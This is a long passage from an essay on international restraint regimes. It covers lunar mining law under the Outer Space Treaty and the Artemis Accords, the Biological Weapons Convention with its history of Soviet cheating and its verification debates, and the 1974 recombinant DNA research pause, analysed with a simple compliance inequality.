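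A state can easily drop the deeper commitment of the Moon Agreement, as Saudi Arabia did. It was a party to the agreement when it joined the American-led Artemis Accords, which take a more permissive view of mining, and in January 2023 it notified the UN that it was withdrawing from the Moon Agreement. Australia belongs to both and sees no conflict between them.

### Who may own what they dig up

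Most states that want to use lunar resources claim a right to own what they remove from the Moon, but not the land itself. In 2015 the United States passed a law entitling its citizens to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" the space resources they obtain, as long as they comply with applicable law, including the country's international obligations. The same act disclaims American sovereignty over any celestial body. In an executive order of April 2020, the United States added that it does not regard outer space as a global commons.

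Other countries passed similar laws. Luxembourg, which hoped to attract mining start-ups, passed a law in 2017 that allows companies to own space resources but requires a government licence to pursue them. The United Arab Emirates provided for permits in its 2019 space law. Under a 2021 Japanese law, a company owns the resources it extracts under a government-approved plan. Japan issued the first licence under this law in 2022 to the company ispace, which planned to sell a small amount of lunar soil to NASA, but its lander crashed in April 2023.

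The argument that such laws are compatible with the treaty starts from Article I, which leaves all states free to use celestial bodies. If use includes taking material, then Article II must instead forbid acquiring the ground itself. The United States has told the UN that the ban covers natural resources only while they are in place. The same principle applies to fishing on the high seas, where no country may own the ocean but a crew owns the fish it has caught. Supporters can also point to some past practice. American astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, Soviet probes brought back a few hundred grams, and both governments treated the material as their own. A few Soviet grains passed into private hands and were sold at auction in New York in 1993. Other states did not object that any of this was appropriation.

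Critics answer that small scientific samples are a poor precedent for an industry. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy distinguish exploration and use from commercial exploitation, and quote an expert who argues that a state cannot simply use its national law to protect private mining in a place that belongs to no nation. Article I requires that use benefit all countries. Article II expressly forbids national appropriation by means of use, so calling an activity "use" does not show that it is allowed.

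The fishing comparison also has a practical weakness, because it works best when the stock replaces itself. A company that removes all the recoverable ice from a crater has no need to claim the crater, since it will leave nothing there that anyone else wants. A rule against owning resources in place does little for latecomers if the first arrival may own everything it digs up.

On the text alone, the permissive reading seems stronger to me for modest extraction. The treaty does not cover material once someone has removed it, and the Moon Agreement needed new provisions to restrict mining. The critics have a stronger case where extraction exhausts a scarce deposit or requires long control of a site. But nobody has the authority to decide between the two readings unless the states concerned agree to let a court do so.

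### Safety zones and permanent bases

The United States has tried to build support for its reading through the Artemis Accords, a political commitment rather than a treaty, which eight space agencies, including NASA, signed in October 2020. In Section 10 the signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Section 11 provides for safety zones, areas around a mission where another operator's activities could reasonably cause harmful interference. A landing rocket throws up dust and stones at high speed, so some distance between missions is a sensible precaution. Signatories are to announce their zones, coordinate with others and respect free access, and each zone should last only as long as the operation needs it.

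Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy compare these zones with those coastal states may declare around offshore installations under the law of the sea. The offshore zones extend no more than 500 metres. The Accords set no maximum radius or time limit, so the size of a lunar zone depends on the nature of the operation and on what seems reasonable to engineers. Section 9, on preserving historic landing sites, raises a similar suspicion. In 2018 the White House's own science office noted that others might see such protection as a subterfuge to secure indefinite rights over lunar territory.

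Nelson explains how a permanent base could amount to exclusive control without any territorial claim. Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction over what it builds on the Moon. Other states must show due regard for its activities and avoid harmful interference under Article IX, and they may visit only by arrangement under Article XII. A state that operates a reactor in one place for decades would therefore control ground that everyone else normally stays away from. Each step is lawful, but the result looks much like the occupation that Article II forbids.

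The best sites are also few. Ice probably survives in craters near the south pole that never receive sunlight, while some nearby ridges are lit for most of the year and could supply solar power. A country that settled first on one of these ridges would leave its rivals with worse choices. When NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered faster work on a lunar reactor in August 2025, he warned that the first country to install one could declare a keep-out zone and hinder the American programme. Critics accuse the Accords of permitting roughly what he feared a rival might do.

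Such a zone would be easy to see from orbit, but states would find it much harder to agree that it was a breach, since its owner could cite safety and its promise to leave eventually. The outside penalty in the inequality depends on other states both noticing the act and being persuaded that it is a breach. Persuading them was trivial for a declaration of sovereignty, but it may be the weak point of Article II from now on.

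### The position in late 2026

NASA (2026) welcomed Vietnam as the 78th signatory of the Accords on 28 October 2026. A month earlier, when there were 76 signatories, NASA said that nearly two-thirds of the Outer Space Treaty's signatories had joined. Russia and China have not joined, and Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy point out that American domestic law is an obstacle to China's joining. Seventy-eight governments can do a lot to establish a reading of the treaty through practice, but most of them have no means of mining the Moon and gave up nothing by signing.

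The Artemis II crew flew around the Moon and returned in April 2026. Nelson describes a schedule that puts the first crewed landing since 1972 in "early 2028", which he considers optimistic. In autumn 2026, NASA awarded contracts for what the manager of its Moon Base programme called a permanent outpost at the south pole. One is for a mission that will carry a nuclear-powered rover to drill about a metre down and assess ice and other resources. Its target launch date is late 2028.

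China and Russia are planning a base in the same region, the International Lunar Research Station. They agreed to cooperate on it in 2021, signed a memorandum in 2025 on building a nuclear power plant for it, and aim to have a first version working by about 2035. Neither base exists yet. One firm, Bluefors, has signed a contract potentially worth $300 million to buy lunar helium-3, a rare isotope used in cooling quantum computers, from the start-up Interlune. These buyers and governments no longer see G as close to zero, but nobody has shown that lunar mining can be profitable.

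A working group that the UN's space committee set up in 2021 is still negotiating and is due to recommend principles on space resources by 2027. Its draft of 28 April 2026 is full of square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. One provision repeats the Accords' formula on extraction almost word for word, with a bracketed condition that the extraction comply fully with the principles. As Nelson observes, the word "inherently" is important here because it lets states agree that extraction is not always appropriation without agreeing on when it is.

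China has proposed that no state may permanently occupy resources in place so as to exclude others, or keep exclusive use of neighbouring ground that it is not using for research or extraction. This would limit safety zones, although a Chinese-Russian station with its own reactor and landing pads would also need some clear ground. Russia wants the group to treat the Moon Agreement, which Russia never joined, as part of existing space law, and to consider an international body modelled on the one that regulates seabed mining. The United States told the space committee's legal subcommittee in April 2026 that it will accept only high-level, non-binding principles, and that discussing how to share the benefits of resources that nobody has yet extracted on a large scale is counterproductive.

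That last position would postpone the argument until some states have mines to protect. The 1967 bargain was possible largely because neither superpower knew who would have such interests. The working group can still draw on a little of that uncertainty, since nobody can be sure whether American or Chinese crews will settle the best sites first. But its principles will be voluntary, so a state that ignores them will break no new legal obligation.

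## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban that no one could check

The Biological Weapons Convention required at least one of its members to give up weapons it wanted. The Soviet Union helped write the ban, signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Inspectors had no right to enter its laboratories, and other governments learned the scale of the work only when insiders described it. No good evidence of violations has emerged against most of the other parties, and no government claims a right to these weapons. But many of these states may never have wanted them, which makes their record harder to interpret.

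### The American renunciation

The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office. States could still develop and store them, and many that joined the protocol reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The United States had not ratified it, and had run an offensive biological programme since the Second World War.

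President Richard Nixon ended that programme on 25 November 1969. He renounced biological warfare, told the Defense Department to dispose of its stocks, and limited research to defensive work such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a specialist who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years recalls Nixon's hope that the American example would contribute to peace between nations.

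Nixon also had practical reasons. His officials doubted that the weapons were of much military use, since they act slowly, depend on the weather and can harm the side that releases them. The United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled Nixon saying that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. A cheap means of mass killing would mostly have helped poorer countries threaten the United States. The United States therefore estimated that it was giving up only a small gain (G in the earlier inequality).

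Britain had abandoned its offensive work in the 1950s and was already proposing a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same treaty, but in March 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons first. That August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It mostly confirmed in law what the United States and Britain had already decided on their own.

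### A ban defined by purpose

Article I bars states from making, storing or obtaining biological agents and toxins unless the kind and the amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bars weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile ends. Because Article I does not list forbidden organisms, nobody had to amend it to cover those made by splicing genes between species, which scientists learned to do soon after governments signed the treaty.

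The drawback is that the same work can be lawful or a breach depending on its purpose. Researchers have to study a disease to protect people from it, and an observer who saw everything in their laboratory might still not know what the work was for. (A rule about an AI system's values would run into a similar difficulty.) Quantity gives some indication of purpose, since a vaccine project rarely needs a stock large enough for military use, but the treaty sets no thresholds.

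Even a government that takes the rule seriously can interpret it loosely. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb, without live agent, to learn how such a weapon would behave. American officials called the work defensive. Some government lawyers had doubted that the treaty allowed it, and the United States would probably have been alarmed to find a rival doing the same in secret.

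### Why the treaty has no inspectors

The Soviet Union had for decades treated foreign inspection on its territory as a cover for spying, so it probably would not have signed a treaty that required it. British and American officials also doubted that inspection could work, because biological facilities can be small and much of their equipment has ordinary medical uses. Both governments had already given up biological weapons, so they thought an unverified ban was better than none. If the Soviet Union cheated, they would still have nuclear weapons to deter it.

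Governments have since found further reasons to keep inspectors out. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention* explains that states fear inspections could expose commercial secrets and compromise the security of their biodefence laboratories. It adds that a site can be cleaned quickly, which makes a visit less useful if the owner expects it.

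The treaty provides for no inspections, but a state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may investigate, and all parties promise to cooperate if it does. However, the treaty's depositaries, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, were all permanent members of the Council, so each could veto an investigation of itself. Britain's 1969 draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use of the weapons, but the negotiators dropped this provision. The Secretary-General later acquired this power outside the treaty, though it does not cover a hidden programme whose weapons are never used.

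No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members of the Council abstained. Most governments thought the charge baseless, and Russia had already failed to persuade the other parties in consultations under Article V.

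A party may also withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Soviet leadership instead stayed in and hid what it was doing, which let it keep benefiting from everyone else's restraint.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In 1973 and 1974, soon after signing the convention, its leaders expanded the effort and set up Biopreparat, which ran research institutes and production plants for the military under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme continued throughout the Soviet Union's membership of the treaty and ended, at least officially, in 1992. Nobody disputes that it was vast, but the exact size of its workforce is uncertain because estimates depend heavily on the memories of former insiders. The highest estimates put it at 60,000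 people at its peak in the 1980s, including those at purely military sites.

The clearest outward sign was an accident in April 1979, when a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Reports reached the West within months. In March 1980, while the treaty's parties were meeting for their first review conference, the United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government again blamed contaminated meat.

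The story could have been true, since anthrax infects livestock and people do catch it from meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to present their account, and several American scientists found it plausible. One was the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who in the 1960s had urged the US government to give up biological weapons. Four years later Meselson led a team to the city. They interviewed the families of the dead and mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. Two local pathologists had also hidden notes and tissue samples, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

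Thirteen years passed between the accident and a convincing public explanation, even though dozens of people had died in a large city. A programme with no such accident would have been even harder to detect. Satellites could photograph suspicious buildings but not show what happened inside them. The decisive information came from people such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described an effort much larger than most Western analysts had imagined.

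George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme, but in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him while he was reforming the Soviet Union and ending the Cold War. Secrecy had kept p, the chance of detection, low for most of the programme's life. When p rose, L, the loss that others would impose, was still modest because Bush and Thatcher had more important business with Gorbachev.

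The lack of inspections may also have made cheating more attractive. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991 and finding no sign of an offensive programme. This is one man's account, and he had reasons to present himself well. But if other officials sincerely shared his earlier belief, the lack of inspections, which hid Soviet cheating, also kept the Soviet Union from seeing that the United States was complying.

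In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the offensive programme and banned further work on it. In May of that year he told a newspaper that military work had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk, where he had been Communist Party chief at the time of the accident. In September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open sites to one another. Western teams visited Russian civilian facilities in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams then visited American and British ones, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Visits to military sites were supposed to follow, but the three governments never agreed on the terms. Russia insisted on strict reciprocity, and by the mid-1990s the visits had stopped. No foreign inspector has been inside the main Russian military laboratories.

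### What inspectors found and missed in Iraq

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, when the Gulf War ceasefire required it to disarm. Its earlier weapons programme was therefore not a straightforward breach by a full party. Iraq's case is still useful evidence about inspection, because the UN inspectors who arrived in 1991 had far stronger powers than any treaty is likely to grant. They could go almost anywhere, and sanctions remained in force while they worked.

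Even so, the inspectors needed four years to establish that Iraq had made biological weapons. They visited its main production site in 1991 without recognising it, and Iraq maintained that the plant made animal feed. Suppliers' records later showed that Iraq had imported far more material than its hospitals could have used, which led Iraq to admit to offensive production in July 1995. It did not admit that it had filled weapons until after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the programme, defected the following month.

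The United States later made the opposite mistake when it invaded Iraq in 2003, partly on the claim that the country still had an active biological weapons programme. Its own search teams found none. When outsiders cannot reliably check compliance, they may accuse a state that has complied or miss one that has not, and either error weakens the link between breaking the rule and being punished for it.

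### Why most states seem to have held back

The convention had 165 parties in 2011 and 184 in 2022, according to CBW Events, and The Washington Times (2025) reports 189. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared and that the convention deserves much of the credit.

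Nobody can check that record properly. A 1985 list of known violators would have omitted the Soviet Union or marked it only as suspected. South Africa, another party, ran a secret programme in the 1980s that became widely known only after apartheid ended. Today's suspicions come mostly from American intelligence. The Arms Control Association reports that an American assessment covering 2002 and 2003 named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria as possessing or pursuing the weapons. In its latest compliance report, the State Department (2025) includes entries for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and accuses North Korea of running a national offensive programme, as Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) describes. Other governments have no neutral body that could test these claims.

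If most of the remaining parties have complied, low military value explains much of their compliance. Britain and the United States gave up their biological weapons before the treaty existed, and both had nuclear weapons. Iraq used chemical weapons heavily against Iran in the 1980s but is not known to have used the biological weapons it later had. The 1925 protocol banned the use of both, so the difference probably lay in how useful Iraqi commanders thought each weapon was and how severe a response they feared.

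But governments can judge a weapon's military value differently. The Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear arsenal by the 1980s and still spent heavily on biological weapons. Its scientists had persuaded the leadership that new genetic methods could overcome the defects of the older ones. A restraint that relies on the forbidden thing being useless can fail when someone thinks of a new way to use it.

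A widely shared belief that biological weapons are illegitimate also seems to matter. In her foreword to UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, credits the convention with establishing a powerful norm against them. The best evidence for this norm is how violators behave. Nuclear states display their missiles in parades, but the Soviet Union disguised its biological institutes as drug companies and lied about its dead. Hiding a weapons program restricts whom a state can hire, makes testing difficult, and leaves the state unable to deter anyone with a weapon it denies having.

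The norm also reaches beyond the treaty's members. Israel has never joined, and Egypt signed in 1972 but has not ratified, yet neither claims a right to biological weapons. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, because revulsion at deliberately spreading disease is much older than 1972. The treaty probably extended a norm against using the weapons into one against having them, and gave governments a reason to write the ban into domestic criminal law. That can raise C, the loss that a violator bears even if nobody abroad finds out, in countries where courts and officials take such laws seriously, but it did very little in the Soviet Union.

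On this evidence, low military value did most to restrain the major powers, and the norm discouraged anyone else from pursuing the weapons openly. The treaty strengthened the norm but did not restrain the one great power known to have wanted the weapons badly. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that states comply easily with rules that require little of them. The convention required little of the United States but a great deal of the Soviet Union, which broke it.

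### What inspection adds for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, gives some idea of the difference inspectors might have made to the ban on biological weapons. Its members declare their stockpiles and certain chemical plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check them. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. Some members had valued these weapons enough to keep them for decades, so the treaty required a considerable change in their behaviour.

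China shows how inspection can settle suspicions. It declared a small former chemical weapons programme in 1997, and the OPCW had verified its dismantling through more than 500 inspections by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. American accusations about Chinese chemical weapons have become milder in recent years, but the United States still voices concern about China's biological research, which no international body inspects. In its 2025 assessment, the United States again complained that China had not disclosed details of its past offensive work, according to The Washington Times. The two fields differ in other ways, but a state with nothing to hide can at least demonstrate this to chemical inspectors.

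The chemical treaty also avoids the Security Council veto. Any member can request a surprise inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. No state made such a request in the treaty's first 25 years, even when it had strong suspicions. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing or prompt a request in return.

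OPCW inspectors mostly check what states declare, and they have missed serious violations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept part of its programme, and investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. In September 2017, the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, a type first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain held Russia responsible, which Russia denies.

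The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, delivered in October 2026, addresses both cases. It welcomes the destruction that August of 42 munitions left from the programme of Syria's former ruler, Bashar al-Assad. It accuses Russia of using Novichok against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, and says Russia "highly likely" poisoned him with a toxin in 2024. If Russia did poison him with a toxin, it broke both conventions, since the biological treaty covers toxins too.

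Inspection still helped after these failures. OPCW laboratories confirmed which poison the Salisbury attackers had used, and more than twenty countries expelled Russian officials. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them only after Assad had fallen. The system is much better at verifying the destruction of large stockpiles than at finding small hidden ones. Hidden biological weapons would be even harder to find, because organisms multiply and a state would not need to keep a large stock.

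### Declarations and the failed protocol

The parties to the biological convention first tried to make up for the lack of inspectors by agreeing, in 1986, to exchange information each year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Diplomats call these declarations confidence-building measures, and nobody checks them. The declarations the Soviet Union submitted in the late 1980s omitted its offensive programme.

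Many states still file no declaration. According to figures that Georgetown Security Studies Review takes from the treaty office's 2025 annual report, 113 states filed, about 60 percent of the membership, and 74 of them restricted access, so the public could read only 39 declarations. Many poorer states lack the staff to file, so a missing declaration is weak evidence of a violation. A false declaration can also look as complete as an honest one. Declarations are most useful when another source, such as a defector or a trade record, gives someone a reason to check them.

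After the revelations about Iraq and the Soviet Union, governments negotiated a legally binding protocol to the treaty. The 2001 draft would have required declarations from the most relevant facilities, created an organisation to visit some of them at random, and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July. American officials said the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and the trade secrets of American drug companies.

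Evidence supported the first half of this objection. UN inspectors had walked through Iraq's main plant without recognising it, and the protocol's visitors would have had weaker powers. But the protocol could have been useful without catching every cheat. Under it, a programme like Biopreparat would have had to keep false records consistent for years and prepare dozens of sites for possible visits, and each additional person involved could have defected, as Pasechnik had. It is doubtful that this would have deterred the Soviet leadership, given how little they suffered when the truth came out.

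The talks ended because their rules required consensus. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), Guthrie recalls that several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, and he argues that they could have done so under different rules. The resulting verification system would not have covered the country with the world's largest biodefence programme, and Russia would have had less reason to accept visits that its main rival had refused.

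### The working group since 2022

Verification returned to the formal agenda only in December 2022, when the parties' ninth review conference set up a working group to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. Compliance and verification was one of the group's seven topics. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, said at a later meeting that this broke a 21-year deadlock, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States had helped by proposing a working group in 2021, though it did not endorse inspections.

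The group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, hoped to finish in December 2025. When that session closed, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report and were beginning page 21 of 29. They met again in February 2026 and from 17 to 21 August. In August they adopted only a procedural report, recording that the meeting had taken place. By the treaty office's calculation, they had by then agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the text.

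That percentage makes the outcome look closer than it may be. On the first day in August, some delegations declined to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. Each agreed paragraph is provisional, so if the whole report fails, no state has to stand by any part of it. Some of the hardest remaining disputes are about trade more than verification. Countries that import biological materials and equipment want to be able to challenge refusals to sell to them, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, from the American security organisation NTI, describes these transfer controls as still deeply contested. Because decisions require consensus, a state can hold up verification until it gets what it wants on trade.

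Even a full agreement in December would not create inspections. According to The Trench, the draft proposes another working group to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. In August the United States questioned the reference to legally binding arrangements, while India wanted any system to treat all states equally. Delegates settled almost all of the wording on what the future talks might cover. Iran and Russia have raised the main objections to the draft's overall direction.

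The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. The parties' annual meeting follows on 14 to 16 December and is to set dates for the tenth review conference in 2027. Meyer warned that if that conference only starts new processes, the measures themselves might have to wait for the next one, in 2032. Bencini fears that the whole effort could collapse after a failure in December. Guthrie reports that a few delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which would cover investigations of alleged use but would not help find a secret laboratory.

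### The proposed AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised diplomats because Washington had resisted verification for a quarter of a century. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel 2025) recommends using the political opening instead of dwelling on the proposal's details.

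The White House published no plan, and the United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the December 2025 session. Instead, it held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI might eventually support verification measures, but he did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end of his speech. CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session describe several American interventions, but no proposal for an AI system.

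A modest version could still be useful. The Georgetown article suggests a voluntary one-year trial in which software would compare states' declarations with scientific papers, patents and purchasing records. If a laboratory that usually published a lot suddenly stopped, the software could alert a human analyst, and a government could then ask for an explanation under Article V. Iraq's import records suggest that such comparisons can expose a lie. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is also pursuing a pilot that uses AI to look for signs of high-risk work.

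Such a system would reveal most about countries that already publish a lot. It could not read the 74 restricted declarations unless governments shared them, and it might flag mostly open societies while missing a closed one. It would also need a trusted operator, and few governments would let the United States use software they could not examine to judge their compliance. The American government also has fewer people working on the problem than before. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), relaying a *Washington Post* report, says that the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Joe Biden's presidency and has at times since had nobody working solely on biosecurity.

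## The recombinant DNA pause: restraint within a small, funded profession

In July 1974, while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, eleven American scientists asked biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of genetic experiment. They could not punish anyone who refused, but as far as anyone knows, no laboratory did. The pause lasted seven months, until an international meeting replaced it with safety rules. It is the best-known case of scientists restraining themselves, but it was short, and the scientists who kept it depended heavily on one another and on a single government funder.

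### What biologists had learned to do

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often from unrelated species. If they put this DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides, which gives researchers a large supply of a gene they want to study. Biologists also hoped to make bacteria produce useful proteins such as insulin.

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals. The obvious next step was to put the result into *E. coli*, the bacterium that researchers in the field mostly used, which also lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that such bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and carry a cancer-causing gene there. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a detailed case study, Berg was annoyed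 at first. He then talked to colleagues, who thought the risk was small but could not argue that it was zero, and he dropped the experiment.

Because of this restraint, Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz lost what she considered a very good thesis project. She did not want to be responsible for even a tiny chance of killing a million people. In 1973 a fellow student, John Morrow, joined Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in an important gene-cloning experiment that she had felt unable to do.

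At a conference in the United States in June 1973, Boyer described a much easier way of joining DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited and alarmed, and voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. A smaller majority voted to publish the request. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the meeting, wrote the letter, which appeared in *Science* that September. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

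Meanwhile, other laboratories were asking for the materials to use the new method. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some requests came from scientists planning the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. One laboratory's restraint would achieve little if others went ahead, so in April 1974 his committee decided to ask everyone to stop.

### What the 1974 letter asked for

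In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading.

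The letter was more lenient about putting other animal DNA into bacteria, asking scientists only to weigh such plans carefully. Several of the signatories, including Cohen, Boyer and David Hogness, were already doing experiments of this kind with DNA from frogs and fruit flies. Cohen and Boyer did give something up, since they had also worked on antibiotic resistance, but the committee's limits let some of its members' most promising work continue. Grace notes that the committee kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

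The pause therefore had some depth, but less than its fame suggests. Downs and colleagues would expect high compliance with such a rule, because the people who wrote it chose it with compliance in mind.

The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government agency that paid for most of this research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early the following year. A scientist who agreed to wait could therefore expect a decision within months.

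### From a pause to graded rules

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, more than fifty of them from outside the United States, along with lawyers, officials and some fifteen journalists. Participants disagreed so sharply that the organisers planned to avoid a vote, which they expected to lose. On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists and their institutions might have to pay for any harm their experiments caused. Berg recalled that several scientists "blanched", and he thought the lawyers' talks changed the outcome.

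The next day Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, asked for a show of hands after all. One observer never counted more than five or six people against any point. The opponents included Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, both of whom had signed the 1974 letter.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work proceed under precautions that matched its estimated risk. It described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats, prompt disinfection and a ban on eating and smoking at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers, treated exhaust air and bacteria weakened so they could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including those with genes from highly dangerous microbes. The precautions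 were to start strict and change as people learned more.

In June 1976 the NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines. Forty-eight biologists had complained that an earlier draft weakened the recommendations, and the agency had held public hearings. The NIH enforced the guidelines through its contracts rather than by law, so an institution that broke them could lose its funding. By 2010 the agency had revised them nearly thirty times, and most recombinant DNA experiments had long since become unregulated.

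A temporary request had become a permanent system with exceptions, levels and a procedure for changing them. The strict pause lasted only from July 1974 to February 1975, but Watson remembered waiting about two years to do the experiments he wanted.

### Why laboratories kept the pause

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that many scientists protested against the pause but that all of them observed it. Grace reaches the same conclusion. Much of the evidence comes from Berg and Singer, who helped organise the pause and had reason to remember it favourably. Nobody inspected laboratories to check compliance. Still, historians and journalists have studied the episode closely, several participants later attacked the process, and none of them seems to have named a laboratory that broke the pause.

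The record is believable partly because cheating would have been hard to hide and nearly useless in secret. Few laboratories had mastered the technique in 1974, and they often relied on each other for materials, so a request could reveal what someone was planning. Academic biologists gain from an experiment mainly by publishing it, so a violator could collect most of the gain, G, in the earlier inequality only by raising the chance of detection, p, almost to one.

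For the same reason, the pause can be called "universally observed" only among scientists who worked in the open. The secret Soviet weapons programme also used recombinant DNA, and its leaders did not need to publish the results in a journal.

The letter set no penalty for ignoring the pause, but its readers had reason to expect one. Berg announced the letter at a press conference on 18 July 1974, and the director of the NIH promised the same day to act promptly on its recommendations. A biologist who ignored the pause would soon have to ask the NIH for money, and colleagues who had observed it would probably review the application. Grace is right that nobody enforced the pause, but the funder's support may still have deterred people from breaking it.

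The pause's short duration also reduced the temptation to break it. A laboratory that broke the pause would have gained a few months' lead over its rivals, but risked a reaction that could delay everyone for much longer. Brenner warned at Asilomar that the government would intervene if scientists did nothing, and many participants cared more about avoiding legislation than about any particular hazard. They hoped to keep control of their field by restraining themselves for a while. A long reflection lasting centuries could not provide the same incentive, because nobody now alive would benefit from having waited.

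### Breaches of the later guidelines

Researchers complied less fully once the rules were permanent and the potential rewards were larger. In early 1977, laboratories at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), were racing others to isolate the gene for insulin. A researcher there isolated the rat gene using carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe enough. William Rutter, the department head, discussed the problem informally with the agency's deputy director, and in March the researcher destroyed the bacteria carrying the gene. He then repeated the work with an approved carrier. In May, Rutter and a colleague announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the earlier breach.

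The laboratory did not tell the university's review board for months, and NIH leaders learned the full story only after a reporter from *Science* called them. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reports that scientists elsewhere wondered how the group had finished so quickly when a Harvard team doing similar experiments was taking much longer. A Senate hearing followed. But repeating the work had delayed UCSF by only about two months, and it still announced its result first.

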